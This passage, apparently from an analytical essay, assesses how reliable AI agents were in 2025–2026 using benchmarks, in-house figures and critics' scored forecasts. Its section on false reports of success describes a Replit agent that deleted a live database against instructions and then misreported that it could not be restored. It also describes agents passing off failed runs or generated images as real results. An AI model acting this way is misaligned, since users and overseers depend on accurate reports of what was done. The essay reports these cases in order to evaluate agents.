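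Hong and colleagues still consider a 65% score a failure, because they would have rejected or returned every piece if a person had submitted it. The criteria the agents met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it crammed in so much information that the chart's point was lost, whereas Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart.

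A month later, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, not even the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

Epoch dropped basic charts from the trial and now partly automates them, because Fable 5.1 can produce an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Removing tasks that agents can do makes the trial harder over time, which affects comparisons between scores from different months. Epoch is also a single small research organisation, and its work needs more judgement than most office jobs do.

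OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives figures for a much larger amount of real work, the tasks OpenAI's researchers hand to agents every day. The table shows the estimated share of those tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
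|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates at least doubled in seven months, but researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the rise may come from people learning which tasks agents can do. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Researchers who know this can delegate the monitoring and write the inference code themselves.

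A 50% success rate is a low standard for reliability. Naam's ratios imply that agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's in-house work and 9 minutes in Google's, compared with his estimate of almost 27 hours from METR's software tasks. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as the researcher described them, an objection Naam discusses. But real requests often have the same problem, and a good employee would point it out.

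Two months before these figures came out, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so an agent that fails most tasks of that length could still meet it. It is also much weaker than what Karpathy had in mind, since his intern remembers what someone explained a few days earlier.

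### Work that depends on judgement

Agents do worst on tasks where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. Companies train agents mainly on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result, and the same training is hard to apply to choosing a research direction.

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a model can meet METR's bar without producing a test that its staff would use. Kapoor told MIT Technology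 Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a narrower kind of judgement. Models were asked to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The right answers came from experienced researchers who had discussed their disagreements, and the test kept only pairs they felt strongly about. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Other human researchers would agree with the same answers an estimated 77% of the time.

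That 77% also shows that people are unreliable at this work, so a user who wants the best proposal should not rely on a single judge, human or AI.

### False reports of success

A failed task wastes some time, but an agent that reports the failure as a success can do much more harm, because the user acts on the result. The investor Jason Lemkin described an extreme case in July 2025. A coding agent from Replit deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it.

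Reporting accurately whether a task succeeded is a separate ability from doing the task. Suppose one agent succeeds 95% of the time and always reports success, while another succeeds 70% of the time but reports 95% of its failures. The first agent's reports of success are right 95% of the time. The second reports success on 71.5 tasks in a hundred, and 70 of those are successes, so its reports of success are right about 98% of the time. The less capable agent may well be the better choice for unsupervised work.

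Newer agents also misreport results, though less dramatically. In a pilot experiment for the Epoch trial described above, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This looks more like a mistake than a deception, but it still misleads the reader.

A case from the Remote Labor Index is harder to excuse. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built only a crude, untextured shape, then used an image generator to make the good-looking picture it delivered. A client could discover this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were generally too optimistic about their own work and rarely looked at it critically, so it gave them a second agent as a critic.

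The evidence is too scattered to say how often agents misreport their results. Most benchmarks record whether the agent finished the task but not what it said about the result. The same tests could easily score how honestly agents report their failures, and users would learn more from that about when to trust an agent than from another point or two on the success rate.

### What checking costs

Defenders of agents reply that people are unreliable too. Companies deal with this by having a second person review contracts, code and accounts, and they could review agents' work the same way.

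The first half of the reply is true but hard to measure. Testers can't measure a person's pass^8 as they do an agent's, because the person remembers the earlier attempts. That memory is an advantage at work. An employee who gets a refund wrong will usually get the next seven right after the manager corrects them, while an agent will repeat the mistake unless someone changes its instructions or its scaffold saves a note.

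Whether checking makes an unreliable agent worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Suppose that a person needs H hours to do a task and B hours to brief an agent and check its work. The agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the whole task again after a failure. Delegating saves time if

B + (1 − p)H < H, or B < pH

At OpenAI's 46% success rate, an agent saves time on a three-hour research task if briefing it and checking its work take less than 1 hour 23 minutes. That is often easy, so an agent that fails more than half the time can still save its user a lot of work. But for someone who could book the flight to Paris in ten minutes, describing the trip and then checking the dates, airports, fare and baggage might take eight, so the agent would need a success rate above 80% to save time.

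The formula overstates the time lost when an agent fails, because a person can often make a few corrections instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the failures that checking misses. If checking misses a share m of failures, and each missed failure takes L hours to put right, delegating adds (1 − p)mL hours per task on average. Suppose an agent pays invoices correctly 95% of the time, a clerk catches nine in ten of its errors, and a missed error takes 40 hours to sort out. The added time is 0.05 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes per invoice, which is probably longer than paying it by hand would take.

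Having another model check the work would be much cheaper. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an agent that opened both sets of files and judged whether the client would accept the work. After calibration on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. So at most about a third of the work it approved was good enough. For Opus 4.8, the share was at most 44%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a client who relied on it would have paid for a lot of bad work. Judging a 3D model requires operating 3D software, which the agents were already bad at. The shared errors that Toloka found suggest another problem, because a checker that misreads a policy in the same way as the worker will approve the mistake.

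The freelance projects had an average price of $600. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, not counting the time spent checking the work. The true figure is lower because many projects used less than the full budget, and a client who knew which jobs suit agents could do far better. But a client who gave agents every project would probably have lost money in July 2026.

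An agent's work is easiest to check when a program can test it, as with code, or a person can judge it at a glance. Epoch can delegate its basic charts because an employee can see within seconds whether a chart is acceptable. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it and tests the repair, leaving an engineer with one decision, whether to put the repair into use, at the point where a mistake would start to have consequences.

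People who can use agents for such work use them heavily. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months' access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. The question was hypothetical, the researchers didn't pay for the agents, and OpenAI sells them. The same researchers complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop".

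METR looked for an effect on results as well as on activity. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check the explanation. Still, this acceleration would be surprising if agents were useless.

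### Verdicts

Marcus's prediction that agents in 2025 would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases" was right for that year. At the end of 2025, the best agents could do about one freelance project in forty, and the agents that companies were selling for shopping and travel often got stuck. The same prediction would be wrong today, because programmers now hand agents much of their work, with tests to catch the errors, and software is too broad a field to count as a very narrow use case.

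The claim that agents are too unreliable to do most professional work without human review *still holds*. None of the six models in Epoch's November trial met the standard for an employee, OpenAI's agents need help with more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents still report success when they haven't succeeded. Kapoor and Narayanan's narrower claim that average scores hide inconsistency also *still holds*, because reliability rose much less than average accuracy across the 14 models in their 2026 paper.

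Marcus's claim that agents will stay unreliable until someone gives them a proper model of the world is *unscoreable* for now. He hasn't said how to tell whether a language model has formed such a model in training, so he could take any failure as proof that it hasn't. Karpathy's estimate of a decade runs to 2035, so it gets no verdict yet. Agents can now use computers, one of the abilities he said they lacked, but they still depend on saved notes to remember what a user has told them.

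The conclusion that unreliable agents are not useful is *refuted*, though few of the critics drew it. Karpathy was using agents every day when he said they didn't work. An agent that fails half the time can still save hours if its work takes only minutes to check. The critics' advice against using an agent is still sound for a booking that takes ten minutes or a payment that can't be reversed.

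## Whether training, size or scaffolds removed the limits

When an agent does something critics said language models could not do, some critics reply that they were criticising a different kind of system. Kambhampati can point out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is a reasoning model and that he was writing about plain language models. Marcus can point out that much of a coding agent is conventional software. Both said early on what language models would need, so the successes may partly support them, depending on whether training, model size or scaffolds made the difference.

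### Kambhampati's outside checker

Kambhampati's remedy is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe as a loop. For a request such as a three-day trip to Paris, it would work like this:

1. The user states the problem, and the model helps to fill in what the request leaves out, such as a budget.
2. The model proposes a complete plan.
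3. The model translates the plan into the form that each checker needs, such as a timeline or a list of costs.
4. The checkers examine it. "Hard" checkers are programs that test whether the plan is correct, for example whether it stays within the budget. "Soft" checkers judge matters of taste and may be language models themselves.
5. If every hard checker accepts the plan, the user gets it. Otherwise a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

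People help to write the rules for each kind of problem, but nobody steers the model between attempts. If the hard checkers are right, any plan the system returns is valid, but it returns one only if the model eventually proposes a correct plan. With GPT-4, fifteen rounds raised the score to 82% in Blocks World and 70% in Logistics, but only to about 10% in obfuscated Blocks World, where GPT-4 rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

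The loop also helped o1-preview, the first reasoning model. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it an outside checker, the model's score on large Blocks World problems rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds. Its score rose from 13% to 44% on Sokoban and from 10% to 65% on a travel-planning benchmark.

Some of these gains came from having more attempts. If o1-preview had a 24% chance of solving any large Blocks World problem on each attempt, seven independent attempts would solve about 85% of them, so the checker's feedback probably helped as well. The same calculation for Sokoban gives 61%, well above the actual 44%. o1-preview apparently couldn't solve some of those puzzles however often it tried, even with a checker.

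A checker can also be a cheap substitute for reasoning training. On a calendar-scheduling test, the small model GPT-4o mini solved 97% of the problems in a loop with a checker, for $2.48, while the reasoning model o1-mini solved 94% by itself, for $2.70. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports notable improvements from the same loop for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four kinds of scheduling.

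### Whether reasoning models are language models

In October 2024 Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues called o1 "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models. They guessed that OpenAI had trained it to choose reasoning steps much as AlphaGo learned to choose moves in Go, and that it might also search among possible lines of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had not published o1's design, so outsiders could not check these guesses.

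DeepSeek then released R1 in January 2025 and described how it was trained. Some critics said that such systems were "not just LLMs". The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez) pointed out in reply that R1 predicts the next token like any other language model and has no symbolic component. A version called R1-Zero had learned to reason from rewards alone, without worked examples. Sanfilippo concluded that ordinary training on text had already given the model most of what it needed, and he accused critics of changing their terminology to look less wrong.

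Kambhampati's own description soon came close to this. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe reasoning models as transformer language models with further training. A program checks the final answers during that training, so they see it as moving LLM-Modulo's check from the time of use to the time of training. They still object to calling the text a model writes before its answer "thinking", because the answer often doesn't follow logically from that text.

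*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much reasoning training adds. A base model, which had no reasoning training, solved mathematics problems while its reasoning-trained version ran alongside. Wherever the two would have chosen different tokens, the researchers identified the kind of step the trained version was taking, such as checking a result or backtracking, and adjusted the base model's internal activity to encourage it. Adjusting between about 5% and 12% of the tokens recovered roughly 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training mostly taught the models when to use abilities they already had.

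The experiment has limits. The base model relied on the trained one to determine when to act, and none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The same technique recovered only 11% of the improvement in models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. This suggests that imitation teaches some new abilities, which weakens another of Sanfilippo's arguments. He had cited a project that used imitation to teach a model to reason with only about 1,000 examples.

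The two sides now largely agree on how a reasoning model works but disagree about what to call it. The distinction between reasoning models and earlier language models matters for claims about what GPT-4 could do, because GPT-4 lacked the training that reasoning models receive. But it is no defense of the claim that predicting one token at a time makes planning impossible, because R1 also predicts one token at a time.

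### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) argues that Claude Code is that advance and that it vindicates his long campaign for neurosymbolic AI. He pointed to a file in its leaked source code, 3,167 lines long with 486 branch points, written in the style of classical symbolic AI. He thinks Anthropic wrote it because a language model alone is too erratic for exact pattern matching. He wrote, "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He also counts any system that runs code as a hybrid, because the program does an important part of the work.

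This is persuasive for work that has to be exact. A model that writes a program to add up a thousand invoices only has to get the program right, because the computer does the sums. Hybrids can also run on much less energy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites an experiment in which a hybrid planner used nearly a hundred times less than a language model. He adds that the hybrid was built for that one purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea".

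Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, disagrees. He has long argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge. According to Scientific American, he told Nature that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". The same article reports that LeCun considers neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, so the critics also disagree about Marcus's remedy.

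Defenders of language models answer more simply that tools were always part of an agent. Even Auto-GPT was a hybrid by Marcus's definition, and it usually failed. Having symbolic parts therefore can't fully explain why Claude Code succeeds, although having better ones might.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can test these explanations by changing either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other fixed. The CORE-Bench Hard benchmark allows both comparisons. The agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper, and has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. The table combines two pages of a Princeton leaderboard, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*.

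| Scaffold | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% |
| CORE-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% |

Moving Opus 4.5 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code added 36 points, and so did replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code. Marcus is right that the scaffold matters a great deal, but the newer model made an equal difference. *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that the organisers also found mistakes in the marking and declared the benchmark solved after correcting them.

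METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), however, finds no sign that either of these scaffolds lengthens the time horizon of Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 compared with METR's own scaffolds, one of which is little more than the basic agent loop. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly reports that, for a given model, changing the scaffold altered the share of coding tasks solved by at most 8 percentage points, and nearly all of those differences could have been due to chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

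A likely explanation is that a scaffold has a large effect only when it stops a model from doing something it otherwise could. If so, CORE-Agent was limiting Opus 4.5 in this way, while METR's simple loop was not.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large such an obstacle can be. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent must discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave every model the same plain harness with no tools.

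GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in this harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. That is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

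ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways when it came out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on a set of games that is not fully public. The "Provider Adapter" is the harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
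| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models under identical conditions, and each model chooses which notes to keep. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize will publish both scores from now on. Because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, it doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

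The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is on that harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points more than Sol, and GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.4%. The better harness raised Astra's score at maximum effort by 36 points. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% before a harness built by Nvidia enabled it to clear every level.

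Astra's result is hard to reconcile with Marcus's argument, because the adapter improved the model's memory but did not give it a program to solve the puzzles. Astra did invent a compact, almost code-like notation for its notes, which recorded the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. Marcus could call that symbolic reasoning, but the symbols came from the language model, not a separate classical component.

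Conventional code may matter more for weaker models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that a contest for open-source entries was won by a small language model that played by writing and running Python. Astra also wrote programs when another harness let it, including a maze solver for a game with moving guards.

### Turning off written reasoning

The remaining comparison is to have a model answer without first writing out its reasoning, though the effects of reasoning training remain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), a LessWrong post from September 2026, does this for 37 sets of problems with known human times. Its time horizons, like METR's main figures, are for 50% success.

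For GPT-5.5 the horizon was about 3 minutes. Astra's is harder to estimate because it got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, which left too few hard problems to fit a curve reliably. A direct fit to the short-answer problems gave 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

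A commenter rightly objected that the assumption of complete failure produces the upper end of that range, and that Astra might well solve some problems that take two to four hours. The safest conclusion is that Astra's horizon is probably above 8 minutes, but it varied widely between problem sets. On those that allowed a separate estimate, it ran from 15 seconds for a number puzzle called KenKen to 2.6 hours for monitoring another AI.

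With written reasoning and tools, the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's software tasks. The problems are too different to calculate an exact ratio, but written reasoning and tools account for much of what agents can do. They don't account for all of it, since Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets when neither model could write anything out.

One of those sets bears on the claim that a model can't plan if it answers immediately, a reading of "LLMs can't plan" that had no verdict earlier. Astra got 70% right on the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning, while GPT-5.5 got 37%. Each answer was a single token, so the test doesn't show that Astra could write out a whole valid plan this way. The claim still has no verdict, but it looks weaker.

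The researchers also tried padding the prompt with a count from 1 upwards. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to 89%. The numbers were unrelated to the problem, so the extra tokens presumably gave the model more room to compute. This fits Kambhampati and colleagues' warning that the tokens before an answer can help without being a record of thought. However, the padding had little effect on several other problem sets and lowered the score on one.

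ARC-AGI-3 gives a less strict version of the test. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, though it could keep written notes between moves. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" and only 17.5% with low effort. Perhaps at low effort it reasoned in private text that the harness discarded, and at "none" it put more of its reasoning into the notes, which the harness kept.

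### What removed each limit

Size is the hardest cause to isolate, because companies rarely publish it and a new model usually differs from the last in its training as well. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are the same size, though only R1 could add long lists of numbers. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, solved almost no obfuscated planning problems. Size alone evidently did not remove these limits, although larger models may gain more from the same training.

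| Limitation | Best-supported cause of the improvement | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reasoning training | Strong: the gains appeared without tools, and large models without the training failed |
| Error accumulation | Reasoning training, with voting and checks as an alternative | Strong for sums and puzzles, moderate for real work |
| Coherence | Better models and better memory together | Moderate: ARC-AGI-3 separates the two, but only in games |
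| Computer use | Better models, particularly at finding things on the screen | Weak: models, scaffolds and tasks changed together |
| Consistency | Only partly improved; clearer instructions help | Moderate: repeated runs of the same tasks, but on older models |

For errors in real work, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes longer time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. The analysis compares successive models, so it can't show how much of the change came from reasoning training.

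### Credit for the critics

Kambhampati and colleagues came closest to foreseeing the remedy. In early 2024 they wrote that plans approved by outside checkers would make better training material, and that a model could not improve itself by training on plans that only it had judged. Reasoning training relies on outside checks in this way. They also observed that automated programming already used loops like LLM-Modulo, a description that fits today's coding agents well. But they reported that fine-tuning had done little to improve planning, and they expected the checker to be needed every time the model made a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro planned well without one, although guaranteeing that a plan is correct still requires a checker.

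Marcus was right that conventional code would make language models more useful, but he underestimated how useful. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) argued for hybrids and predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out", though not disappear completely. A year later, his *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* granted that models could make up for their weaknesses by writing Python, "but even this is not reliable". Agents that write and run code then became the most successful kind. Marcus later said that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic. This holds as part of the explanation but is *refuted* as a complete one, because a newer model in the same scaffold did far better.

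LeCun ruled out this kind of remedy when he insisted on a non-autoregressive design. Karpathy expected years of further work on language models to solve the problems, which is broadly what has happened so far.

Kambhampati deserves credit for predicting, from his explanation, that outside checks would help. But a critic's wrong forecast should still count as wrong, however good the reasoning behind it, because it misled anyone who relied on it to decide whether to use agents.

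Kambhampati always made an exception for systems with an outside checker, so their successes don't count against his claims. But his group made "large reasoning model" a separate category only after OpenAI released o1, so that category can't narrow his earlier claims about language models.

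## Critics' dated forecasts, converted into scores

Few critics of agents dated their forecasts, so few of those forecasts can be scored. The main exception is Marcus, who publishes a list of predictions for each year and grades himself when the year is over.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual score in 1950, for weather forecasts. The forecaster states a probability p that something will happen. The outcome o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

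Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. Suppose a forecaster made three predictions about agents in January:

| Prediction for the year | Probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent passes 80% on a named benchmark | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
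| An agent wins a named computer game | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| A named company withdraws its agent | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

The average score is 0.22, barely better than assigning 50% to every outcome, because one fairly confident mistake offset most of the gain from the other two forecasts.

Exaggerating doesn't help the forecaster. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, the score they should expect is

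q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q.

The formula requires a probability (p), a criterion for deciding the outcome (o), and a date. Without a criterion, two judges can look at the same events and disagree about o, and a forecast that something will happen can never turn out false if it has no date.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have all three. She explains in *hurtling through 2026* (2026) that in each of five categories she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one at about 20%. If those probabilities are right, her average score should be near 0.16. Even so, when she graded the forecasts in mid-2026, she found one about mathematics more ambiguous than she had assumed.

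### Putting numbers on words

Marcus's lists contain no probabilities, but his 2025 list sorts its 25 predictions by confidence, with 17 marked high, six medium and two low. A scorer can replace each label with a range of probabilities and report the score at both ends. The ranges below are one reasonable choice.

| Label | Assumed probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
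| High confidence | 80% to 95% | 0.04 to 0.0025 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Medium confidence | 60% to 80% | 0.16 to 0.04 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Low confidence | 20% to 50% | 0.64 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.25 |

The scorer has to choose the probability ranges before looking at the outcomes, and use the same end of the range for every forecast. Otherwise a scorer who favors the critics could assume 95% for the forecasts that came true and 80% for those that didn't.

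### Seven predictions for 2024

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for that year. None concerned agents, but they led to an unusually detailed public argument about how to grade them. At the start of 2025, he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released.

Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka's method was to write out the opposite of each prediction and ask whether the original or the opposite now looked more correct. He then gave each item between 0 and 1 for accuracy. (A "moat" is an advantage that protects a company from competitors.)

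| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's opposite | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies don't often have to cut prices to compete | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Leading companies can make large profits without much fear of competition | 0.8 |
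| No robust solution to hallucinations | None written, as he thought the item plainly true | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Adoption close to zero, or among the fastest in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high returns, shared by very few or very many companies | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of seven. Habryka thought that four was defensible and that five would be a serious stretch.

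Marcus called the critique uncharitable. He was most annoyed about GPT-5, which he had named as an explicit yardstick. Nearly everyone had thought it was imminent, it hadn't appeared, and he got no credit. In January 2024 one prediction market did give a 76% chance that GPT-5 would be out before 2025. Habryka answered that reasoning models were a bigger advance than GPT-5 would have been. Marcus was right that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024, but the evidence on planning favours Habryka about the size of the advance, since language models failed nearly every obfuscated task until o1 appeared in September 2024. One reader suggested a wording under which Marcus would clearly have been right, that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger-scale training on text as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

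Other readers defended Marcus on adoption, since many companies were trying AI but fewer had put it to lasting use. The phrase "modest lasting adoption" could also mean either that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest part of it would last. Habryka had counted the chipmaker Nvidia when scoring the forecast about profits. Marcus objected that this was Habryka's own definition, and a reader who otherwise sided against Marcus agreed.

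With full credit on those three items, Marcus's total rises from 3.25 to 6.15. The effect on a Brier score is just as large. Marcus attached no confidence labels in 2024, but if each prediction is assigned the "high confidence" range, his own grades give an average between 0.0025 and 0.04. Habryka's grades, with partial credit used as the value of o, give 0.29 to 0.42. A forecast of 50% for every prediction would have scored 0.18 on Habryka's grades. The choice of judge therefore affects Marcus's score far more than the choice of probabilities for the confidence labels.

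### What inverting a prediction can show

Habryka's inversion test is good at finding predictions that would have come true under almost any outcome. For example, Marcus predicted in his 2025 list that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue throughout the year. The opposite prediction is that they would all end within twelve months, which hardly anyone expected, so Marcus deserves little credit for being right. Habryka had a similar complaint about the adoption item. If AI had not spread fast enough to prove such a prediction false, he could not think of a technology that had.

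The test can also mislead, because the result depends on the wording of the opposite. The opposite of "7 to 10 models" is every other number, so a forecaster who commits to a narrow range is more likely to fail. Marcus would have passed with "at least seven", as one reader told him, but that is a weaker claim. Whoever writes the opposite also usually knows what happened, and a prediction that was bold in January can look obvious by December. Inverting the prediction won't reveal how bold it was unless the scorer also finds out what people expected at the time. For GPT-5, the 76% market estimate provides that information.

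### Agents in 2025

Marcus forecast with high confidence that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases." The forecast easily passes the inversion test because the heads of large AI companies were predicting the opposite at the time.

By August, Marcus judged that he had been right so far. Besides the evidence from Carnegie Mellon, he cited a test by the company Penrose, which gave AI systems a year of real data from services such as Stripe and asked them to keep track of account balances. Their errors tended to compound over time. He acknowledged that the test predated ChatGPT agent. For office work and shopping, the year ended much as he had predicted, but his forecast is harder to judge for coding.

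Coding seems too broad to count as a "very narrow" use case, because programmers work on everything from bank accounts to weather models. There is still an argument for calling it narrow, since Newport found that 2025 brought no equivalent of Claude Code or Codex for other kinds of work, which makes programming one exception among hundreds of occupations. But Marcus didn't treat coding as exempt at the time. In August he listed coding agents among the disappointments because they produced a lot of duplicated code that was hard to debug. The following April he called Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", which suggests that he didn't consider coding a niche.

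If coding is not a very narrow use case, the forecast depends on how reliable coding agents were in 2025, and that changed late in the year. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the change to November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Karpathy changed his mind at about the same time, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Yet Opus 4.5 completed only about half of software tasks that take a person five hours, as Cotra noted in early 2026.

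| Reading | Outcome | Score at 80% | Score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding is a very narrow use case | Right | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Coding is not, and "reliable" means nearly always correct | Right | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Coding is not, and "reliable" means good enough to delegate work that tests will check | Wrong | 0.64 | 0.90 |

"Right" is the better grade for Marcus's forecast. The looser standard in the last row is defensible, but it counts against him only if the last few weeks of 2025 outweigh all the earlier months.

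Marcus also predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he and Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this correct and thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, on reading comprehension. In a related question listed on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, the market put the chance that some AI would solve more than four in 2025 at 28%. That estimate scores 0.078, worse than Marcus's score at either end of his range, although market estimates change during the year and this one may have scored better at other times.

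### How Marcus grades himself

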